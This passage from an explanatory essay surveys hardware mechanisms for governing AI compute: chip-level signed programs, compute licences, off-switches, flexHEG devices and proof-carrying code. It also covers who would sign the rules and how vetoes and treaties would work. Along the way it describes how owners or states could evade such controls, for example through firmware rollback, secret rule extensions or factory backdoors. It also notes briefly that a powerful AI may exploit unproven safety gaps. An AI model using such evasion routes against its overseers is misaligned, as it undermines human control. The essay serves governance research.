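1. An engineer writes it elsewhere, because the draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave.
2. The company tests the program and signs it.
3. The AI chip checks the signature itself, on everything down to the small routines for individual calculations. It can't leave this to its host computer, because an intruder may control that computer.
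4. If the signature is missing or wrong, the chip refuses the program.

An intruder might still smuggle data out by running approved routines in an order nobody approved. The draft suggests the chip could also check the order, or the company could approve only larger blocks of code that it has verified as a whole.

The strict rule applies only inside the enclave. AI research consists largely of running new code, and according to the draft, AI models will write and run many of the experiments. These experiments run elsewhere on the company's network, in confined environments, without a full human review. So even a company that controlled its own allowlist and badly wanted it to work would exempt much of its code.

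### Licences for an amount of work

A chip could check for a licence, which would not require anyone to review the program. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", which Kulp and others had proposed at the research organisation RAND in 2024. The chip's owner gets a signed file that permits a set amount of work. The chip checks the file, counts the work it does, and stops or slows down when it reaches the limit.

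The chip can check a licence without an internet connection, but the licence has to resist cheating. The signature prevents forgery, as long as the owner can't change the public key stored on the chip. A device number stops the owner from using one licence on many chips. Each licence also has a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used.

The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, data moved or clock cycles. Clock cycles are easy to count and fairly hard to tamper with, but they pass at the same rate whether the chip is training an AI model or forecasting the weather.

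In RAND's version, a chip without a licence falls back to 1% of its normal speed. Suppose a chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. To reach that in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), a developer would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{15} \times 2{,}592{,}000} \approx 3{,}900 \text{ chips}$$

At 1% speed, the developer would need 390,000 chips. The slowdown would rule out most large training runs but leave each chip usable for small jobs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) makes a similar case against complete shutdowns, which would also disrupt other people's work on the same system.

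If one circuit on the chip checks the licence, an attacker has to defeat only that circuit. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, each controlling some essential piece of its logic:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a random number and sends it out to whoever authorizes use.
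3. The authorizer signs a licence that works only with that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the transistor budget looks tight once the blocks include defences against physical attack.

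This gate blocks operation when it has no valid licence. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days to allow time to repair a broken connection.

The public key is also part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it. This makes tampering harder, but Cooper and colleagues advised against this kind of permanent root key. Petrie would limit the damage from a stolen key by using different keys for different batches of chips, requiring several parties to sign together, and mixing blocks that use different kinds of cryptography. Petrie leaves open who the authorizer would be.

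### A second processor that watches the first

Licences of this kind limit each chip separately, but developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that could follow a computation from chip to chip. An earlier document, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), set two main requirements: nobody should be able to bypass the check without destroying the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

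A flexHEG puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which can read all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip.

Suppose the rules limit a training run to 100 units of computation. Chip A does 40 units, and its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt for 40 to the result. Chip B continues the work, adds 35, and passes on a receipt for 75. Chip C then gets a request for 30 more. That would bring the total to 105, so its guarantee processor blocks the operation.

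Receipts can also record hashes of the training data, or show that the developer ran certain safety tests. A flexHEG could simply report that a run stayed under 100 units, without blocking anything or revealing the exact figure, which would make it a form of remote attestation. Whether it blocks runs or only reports on them, the device could require a firmware update about every three months and stop working without one. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could have the power to approve those updates.

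Petrie and colleagues also suggest basic rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, to limit the power of whoever issues licences. Under these rules, a device without a licence could still work in a small cluster, or run particular models that an authority had signed as safe. The signed models would form an ordinary allowlist. But the authority couldn't reliably withdraw its approvals, and people may discover that a model is dangerous only long after its release.

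### A proof with every program

A chip built to Tegmark and Omohundro's design would run only programs that come with a valid proof, so it would refuse most of today's AI models. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful approved programs generally won't be neural networks, the kind of AI behind the current leading models, because networks seem too messy inside to verify.

In this approach, a neural network would learn a skill, and AI tools would then translate what it learned into ordinary code with a proof. The paper warns that an AI might need roughly human-level ability to translate all of its own knowledge this way, and that this ability could come too late to help. It proposes that a second AI study the first one's network and extract the code instead.

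Someone would still have to train the original network on powerful chips. If those chips ran only programs with proofs, either the training program would need its own proof that the partly trained network couldn't do harm, or some chips would need an exemption.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that requiring a proof of safety is the only safe approach. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is a good argument for any exactly specified property, but people may fail to find a proof that exists, and an AI may do harm that the property doesn't cover.

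### Which parts exist

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Hardware-enforced licences, embedded off-switches and flexHEGs all got the third rating, "requires R&D", which means they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Proof-carrying code isn't among the 20.

| Check | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed programs | Nvidia's H100 checks its firmware at start-up | A chip that checks every program without relying on its host computer |
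| Licences | Chips that count their own operations, and Intel's paid licences for unlocking processor features | Meters and limits that a hostile owner can't alter |
| Embedded off-switches | Compact circuits for random numbers and for checking signatures | An AI chip with the blocks built in |
| flexHEG | Prototypes of parts, such as tests that keep both the model and the questions secret | A guarantee processor in an enclosure that resists a state |
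| Proof-carrying code | Proof checkers and some verified programs | A chip that demands proofs, and requirements that define safe AI |

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but that timetable has already slipped. They estimated that if chip makers built the device into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones in frontier AI. Adding a separate device to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to detach. A firmware change would be faster still but give weaker protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a large share of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system until the old chips wear out or become obsolete.

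### Approving a program and approving its use

When a company runs an AI model, the chip executes a program that mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. The program reads the model's weights and the user's request as data. The same signed program could run a maths tutor or a model trained to write malware, depending on which weights somebody loads. A chip that checks only the program would therefore have little control over what the AI does.

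The gate could also check the weights. A flexHEG, for example, could admit only approved models and require particular safeguards. But an approved model still has to answer requests that nobody has approved. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws in a computer system. The user may want to repair the flaws or exploit them, and the calculation on the chip can be the same in both cases.

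A limit on computation meant for large training runs wouldn't stop a developer from fine-tuning an acceptable model into a harmful one. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with some extra training, and Ansari notes that it typically takes less than 1% of the original computation.

The original, more ambitious plan for flexHEGs was for a device to enforce agreed rules entirely by itself, without any authority needing to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues now think this is unlikely to be feasible, at least at first. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them. Some information therefore has to go to people who can assess these things, so owners lose part of the privacy that made the plan attractive.

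*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, starts from this division. The chip enforces a budget and an expiry date, and people decide whether the agent has done harm and whether to renew its licence. They can consider evidence that no chip could access, such as a complaint from a victim. They can also refuse a renewal for bad reasons, and the chip would enforce that decision just as strictly.

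### Cheaper proofs of narrow claims

Proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. By 2023 people had verified a few complete systems, such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". AI is now making proofs faster and easier. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that does this kind of work, says AI can automate the most difficult and time-consuming parts.

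Computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had predicted something like this in *Prediction* (2025). He explains that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense while it searches for a proof, because the checker will reject it and the AI can try again. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the company Succinct, reports that verifying the mathematics of a design called VEIL took one to two times as long as writing the paper about it, and found a real bug.

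A proof about software can be useful but narrow. A program proven never to crash with a memory error, whatever input it gets, could still give wrong answers or run a dangerous AI model.

Engineers can define a memory error exactly, but a rule that an AI must never help anyone make a biological weapon is much harder to write. Someone would have to define "help" and "weapon" in formal language, for every possible request and answer. An AI could draft the definitions, but they might be so long that few people could tell whether they matched the original rule. Even in Succinct's much simpler project, a mistake in the part that everyone had to trust made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim, although Claude happened to prove the stronger version.

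As proofs become easier to produce, whoever writes the requirements gains more of the power. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with simpler requirements and especially dangerous equipment, such as biohazard laboratories and machines that make DNA. This seems more promising than defining safe AI in general, because a DNA machine does far fewer things than an AI chip and laboratories already have detailed safety rules.

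### How AI data centres differ from phones and PCs

Frontier AI chips have far fewer owners than phones do. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A gatekeeper could know each of these companies, inspect their buildings and talk to their engineers when something went wrong, which Apple can't do for everyone who writes an iPhone app. But start-ups and universities also use AI chips, and they would have much less influence over the gatekeeper.

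The chips are also expensive enough to justify better protection. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept about 1 or 2% in extra cost, or 5% if regulations required it. For a $30,000 chip, that is $300 to $600, or $1,500 with regulation. Mistakes that left chips idle would also be expensive. If a chip stays useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $20 of its price. An outage as long as the one that disabled Oculus headsets would cost the owner of 100,000 such chips about $2 million, not counting delays to the owner's work.

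Phone apps change every few weeks, but an AI company's researchers write new programs all day, and AI agents now write many more. An outside body that had to approve each program would either halt research or approve almost anything. Licences and flexHEGs avoid this problem because they don't require a review of each program.

The most worrying difference is who might attack the gate. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most chip security protects the user from somebody else. Here the attacker may be the user, possibly a government. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look mainly for software flaws, and well-funded criminals to try some physical attacks. A state could cut open a chip and edit its circuits, but it couldn't easily do this to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states.

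### Copy protection under another name

Rohlf (2024) objects that governing AI through hardware is "conceptually very similar" to digital rights management (copy protection). Both put a lock in a device whose owner may want to remove it. Rohlf thinks the lock would have to be nearly perfect, because a state would spend far more on breaking it than anyone spends on jailbreaking an iPhone. Every sufficiently powerful chip would also need the lock, or the attacker would use chips without it.

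Defenders can accept the comparison but point out that a copied film can be shared with everyone, while unlocking one AI chip gives an attacker the use of only that chip. Petrie's design therefore aims to stop people from unlocking 10,000 or more. Rohlf agrees that a lock would be much more useful if the attacker had to repeat the work for every chip. However, a software flaw shared by all the chips could let an attacker unlock them all at once.

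Ansari also argues that the lock needn't be perfect. It could make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave evidence for inspectors to find if a state tampered with its own chips. Inspectors check nuclear sites in a similar way, but film studios never had a comparable way to check disc players in people's homes. Buyers might also benefit, since the think tank CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

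An attacker who unlocked enough chips for long enough could still train a powerful model, whose weights other people could then copy as easily as a film. The lock would therefore have to last for as long as the chips could train such models. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Of the consoles and phones whose protections people have broken, only the Xbox One clearly lasted that long, and its attackers had far less money than a state would.

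## Who would sign the rules for AI chips

A chip that checks for a signed licence or set of rules accepts whatever the right private key has signed. *Resourced Authority* therefore treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority, and calls custody of the key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail".

Under its own scheme, for example, people affected by an AI agent would contribute a special currency for or against letting the agent run. A formula adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, which favours many small contributors over one large one. Five supporters who give 4 units each score $(5 \times \sqrt{4})^2 = 100$, while a single opponent who gives 36 units scores only 36, so the agent keeps running. But the chip checks only the licence, so a key holder who disliked the result could refuse to sign one,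 or could sign one after the agent's supporters had lost.

### Candidates for the key

The manufacturer is the easiest choice, because it already signs its chips' firmware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* considers getting chip makers to participate a bigger obstacle than the technology, and argues that they would prefer one international standard over separate rules for each market. But a manufacturer might want to hinder its competitors, and its government can give it orders. China distrusted Nvidia without publishing evidence of a backdoor, and would have a much stronger case for distrust if Nvidia openly held a key that could stop its chips.

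If the operator of a data centre holds the key that signs the rules, nobody abroad can use it to switch the chips off. This suits a company that wants to protect its models from thieves, but it does little to restrain the company, which can sign looser rules whenever it likes.

One government could restrain the companies on its territory. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a licence for each device, signed by the government of the country where the device is meant to operate. They warn that this would give the government substantially more power over individual users. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also favour a central authority, national or international, which could halt large training runs by refusing to renew licences. National licensing wouldn't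 reassure other countries, though, because a government could license a dangerous project of its own.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions another possible signer, the "counterparty" to an agreement. For instance, American officials might sign the licences for Chinese chips, and Chinese officials might sign those for American chips. This would give each side a strong check on the other, but also a way to shut down the other's AI industry during an unrelated dispute.

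A group of states could share the power to sign the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among all the states where the latest AI chips are made. These states could require chips that start a frontier training run only with several parties' signatures. Countries that only buy chips would presumably have to accept these restrictions without having helped write them.

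A mixed body could include people other than officials. *Resourced Authority* suggests requiring signatures from a minimum number of stakeholder representatives. Petrie would let several independent organisations approve the licences for embedded off-switches, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. More signers make it harder for any one of them to take control of the list. However, Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of shared control, and that it's unclear how to choose the signers or what should happen when one doesn't respond.

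Sharing the key also doesn't help if somebody can tamper with the chips in the factory, where the chips receive the signers' public keys. For two rival blocs, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in every device, one from each bloc. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. This might raise the extra cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. However, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that with processors from several manufacturers, one compromised processor might be enough to sabotage a chip's normal work.

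### How a rule would change

Aarne and Petrie work out the procedure in most detail for the flexHEG, the sealed device that checks an AI chip's work. In their basic version, a rule change goes like this:

1. A small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, agrees on new rules and puts them into a firmware update.
2. Every approver signs the update.
3. The chip's owner installs it. The update contains its own expiry date, for example three months away.
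4. Before that date, the approvers either sign a new update unanimously or extend the current one by a majority.
5. If they do neither, the device locks.

Unanimity makes it hard to use the rules against any approver. It also means that the approver least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be, since the others can't tighten them without its agreement. A larger set of approvers would be slower and more likely to include one with very little concern about AI. Aarne and Petrie would let smaller states share one signature.

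The expiry date forces everyone to move to the latest rules. If updates were voluntary, an owner could report installing one and then secretly return to the old version. Rollback protection would prevent that, but a state could still delay its update until its rivals had installed theirs, and for a while it alone could break the new rules. The first versions might expire after only a month, so that fixes reach every device quickly.

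Without the option to extend, any single approver could stop every chip by refusing to sign. This would be especially dangerous if that approver had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because it could then disable everybody else's.

But an easy extension creates a different problem. Suppose three approvers all sign stricter rules, and one of them secretly extends the old rules and keeps using them in its own data centres. Those chips have no way to detect that a newer version exists. The number of signatures needed for an extension determines which danger is greater:

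| Signatures needed to extend | Who can stop all the chips by refusing | Who can secretly keep the old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Only all three together | Any one approver |
| Two of three | Any two approvers | Any two approvers |
| Three of three | Any one approver | Only all three together |

With a majority rule, two of the three approvers can coerce the third by refusing to extend the current version until the third gives them something, such as access to its technology. The third has only one of the two signatures it needs, so it must give in or let its chips lock. The other two states' chips would lock too, unless they had a way around the device, so the threat works best for states that depend less on AI than their victim does. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome such leverage if it forced an approver to accept more safety or share the benefits of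 AI more fairly.

They propose two other remedies for secret extensions. Chips could report which version they run, although a government might claim that the chips it couldn't account for had been lost in transit. Or each approver could keep its private key inside a flexHEG that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. They leave the details of that design to further research.

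### How many votes make a veto

The approvers could also replace unanimity with a vote, in which a rule passes if it gets $k$ of $n$ votes. If states with $b$ votes oppose it, the supporters have $n - b$. The opponents succeed only if that is less than $k$, so they need

$$b \geq n - k + 1$$

If a rule needs 10 of 15 votes to pass, blocking it takes six, because with only five opposed the other ten can still pass it. Aarne and Petrie say a state needs $n - k$ votes for a veto, or five here, which is one too few. A state that relied on their formula would bargain for five votes and learn only in its first serious dispute that it had no veto.

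They expect every major state to want one, because no mechanism can ensure the rules stay neutral. A majority could, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses.

Suppose three powers each insist on a veto. Under the 10-of-15 rule, a veto takes six votes, so they would need 18 in total, more than exist. Raising the threshold to 12 lowers the number needed for a veto to four, so the powers can take 12 votes and leave three for smaller states. But those three votes would never change a result, because the three powers could pass any rule on their own and any one of them could block it.

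The same formula applies when signers lose their keys, a problem that Petrie and colleagues left open in 2024. The rules could no longer be updated if six keys were lost under the 10-of-15 rule, or if one was lost under unanimity. The 2024 design allows each update to change the list of signers, so the others could replace a lost key as long as enough of them remained to approve an update. Unless something else prevented it, ten signers could also vote to remove the other five.

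### A fallback, a ratchet and a list of permissions

A device whose rules had expired could fall back to its "bill of rights" instead of locking. This permanent baseline lets small clusters run anything. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the size limit for these clusters could depend on how much unregulated computing power people can get anyway, since a stricter limit would achieve little.

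With a generous fallback, everyday work could continue while the approvers argued, and the approvers might not need a way to extend expired rules. States might also accept majority voting more readily if they could always use the fallback. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier AI research, and they think the fallback would be very hard to build into early devices.

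They also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to stop forcing updates. Owners would then install a new version only if it let them do more, so nobody could gradually tighten the rules on chips already sold. But there would also be no way to make owners fix a security flaw or accept a restriction in response to a newly discovered danger.

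A ratchet makes more sense if the rules start out very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces governments advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. Governments might then ban every computation above a moderate size and add exceptions for particular kinds of work. The first restricted chips would go to data centres that only run approved models. Research would pause, then move gradually to the new chips.

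The rules would then list what is allowed, so if approval must be unanimous, one veto would keep an activity illegal, whereas it would keep the activity legal if the rules listed what is forbidden. The most cautious approver would decide what is allowed, and any approver could use its veto to delay a competitor's product. Better algorithms could also make computations below the size limit dangerous, and a ratchet would prevent anyone from lowering the limit.

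### Why a weaker agreement may last longer

States could instead agree that chips will only report what they have done. If one country broke the agreed limits or stopped sending reports, the others would retaliate by other means, probably including abandoning the limits. Aarne and Petrie argue that such an agreement may be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules.

Their model has two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth $W$, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If $p$ is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and $q$ is the chance that the first side to cheat would win a race that didn't, then cheating doesn't pay as long as

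$$W(1 - p)\,q < 1$$

They suggest $W = 1.5$ and $p = 10\%$. They base the second figure partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. A race without any coordination should be riskier than that. With these numbers, a state would need at least a 74% chance of winning before cheating became worthwhile. Other assumptions give quite different thresholds:

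| Value of winning ($W$) | Chance of catastrophe ($p$) | Chance of winning at which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Above a certain value of $p$, cheating is never worthwhile, even for a state that is certain to win any race that avoids catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie give this value as $1/W$, but their own condition implies $1 - 1/W$. For $W = 1.5$, that is 33% instead of 67%, which strengthens their argument because a lower $p$ is enough to deter cheating.

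The type of agreement matters because it affects $q$. When chips only report, a country that catches its rival cheating can immediately use its own chips without limits, so cheating gains only a small lead. If $q$ is 50%, cheating is worth 0.675, well below the value of cooperating. When chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way around them can race ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. If this raised $q$ to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would be unstable. A software flaw would be especially dangerous because it could remove the limits on a huge number of chips at once, and a state might veto the update that fixed it.

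Enforcement could prevent the sudden race that might follow the collapse of a reporting agreement, when every country would still have plenty of unrestricted chips. If a few hours of rule-breaking could give a country a decisive advantage, enforcement would also be safer than reporting, though Aarne and Petrie don't currently find that scenario plausible.

The model makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%. A country that is far ahead may also refuse to join. With an 80% chance of winning and $W = 1.5$, it would prefer the agreement only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. Its rival could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

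The value of 1.5 is a guess, and the conclusions depend heavily on it. The argument about $q$ is more convincing because it doesn't rely on exact numbers, but it holds only if reports expose cheating quickly.

### Limits on the signers

A reporting agreement would also give governments less power to abuse. Someone would still have to sign the firmware that produces the reports, but a chip's user would know what each report contained and could refuse to send it. Aarne and Petrie recommend that any international agreement deal only with genuine threats to international security, and that countries write this limit into their laws or even constitutions. Devices that enforce rules should go only into specialized AI chips, never into personal phones or computers.

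They suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for an operating licence. With $k = 1$, the formula for vetoes implies that all $n$ states would have to refuse to sign before they could disable anyone's chips. This would strongly protect a dissident or an unpopular company, but it would also protect a reckless company with one friendly government.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), one of the device's designers, wants stronger protections for owners and much faster control. No future update should allow an authority to spy on an owner's work. The authority could block computations, but only under policies it had disclosed, so it could not secretly shut down somebody's business. The signers should also be able to make irreversible promises, such as never to restrict a certain kind of computation. Aarne and Petrie agree that such promises would help,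 but they find it hard to express "don't favour particular states" precisely enough for a device to check. An irreversible promise would also remain in force even if it turned out to be a mistake.

Dalrymple would allow policy changes about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe in progress. Chips in isolated data centres could receive the updates through a one-way link that lets no data out. A quorum of signers could change the quorum, so one country could start the system and add others later without replacing the hardware.

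Ten minutes is very little time for several governments to agree, so they would probably have to authorize a small emergency staff or an automatic response in advance. With updates this frequent, a breakdown of only minutes at the signers' end could stop every chip designed to shut down when updates don't arrive. If the chips were designed to keep running instead, an owner could escape an emergency order by cutting the link.

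### Two countries with a veto

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) name the countries that would be in charge. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

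An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would run the agreement. Its decisions would require consensus, and either member could veto the work of a separate technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits on AI training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This is slower than Dalrymple's ten minutes, but it gives one identifiable person the power to act and puts a time limit on any change made without the Council's approval.

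The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site at the data centre. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods on a list of approved AI techniques, so this is another system that forbids everything unlisted. The technical body would keep the list, subject to either country's veto.

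The treaty would initially rely on inspectors because its drafters don't trust existing chips to withstand tampering by their owners. Later chips might include a remote switch that would let the Council disable them if it couldn't verify what they were doing. Since the Council acts by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, either country could apparently block the shutdown of its own chips. The other could then turn to sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage and military strikes, which the draft also authorizes.

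### People without a signature

These designs give the signers much more recourse than they give anyone whose work a chip refuses. Aarne and Petrie's basic procedure settles disagreements among approvers but gives a developer nobody to complain to. Under the MIRI draft, only governments can start a dispute. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the case can go to the Executive Council. A company that lost its training run because an American or Chinese inspector rejected it would therefore have to persuade its own government to complain, and the United States and China would make the final decision.

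*Resourced Authority* comes closer to providing a proper appeal. A finding that an agent has caused harm could be challenged for a set period and then appealed to a slower, more trusted body. The proposal also calls for a pause and review instead of an instant kill switch. But it is meant for agents with a definite community of users, such as an agent that helps run a city's electricity grid, and the paper describes general-purpose chatbots as a poor fit.

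Small developers would mostly depend on exemptions. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform $10^{22}$ operations in about a week, so the treaty would rarely affect a hobbyist. A university that wanted to do a training run ten times larger would have to submit all its code and data and wait for both inspectors.

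If that university were in Brazil, the Brazilian government would have no say. The Council could invite Brazil to its discussions and share secret information with it, but Brazil could vote only if both members agreed to admit it to the Council.
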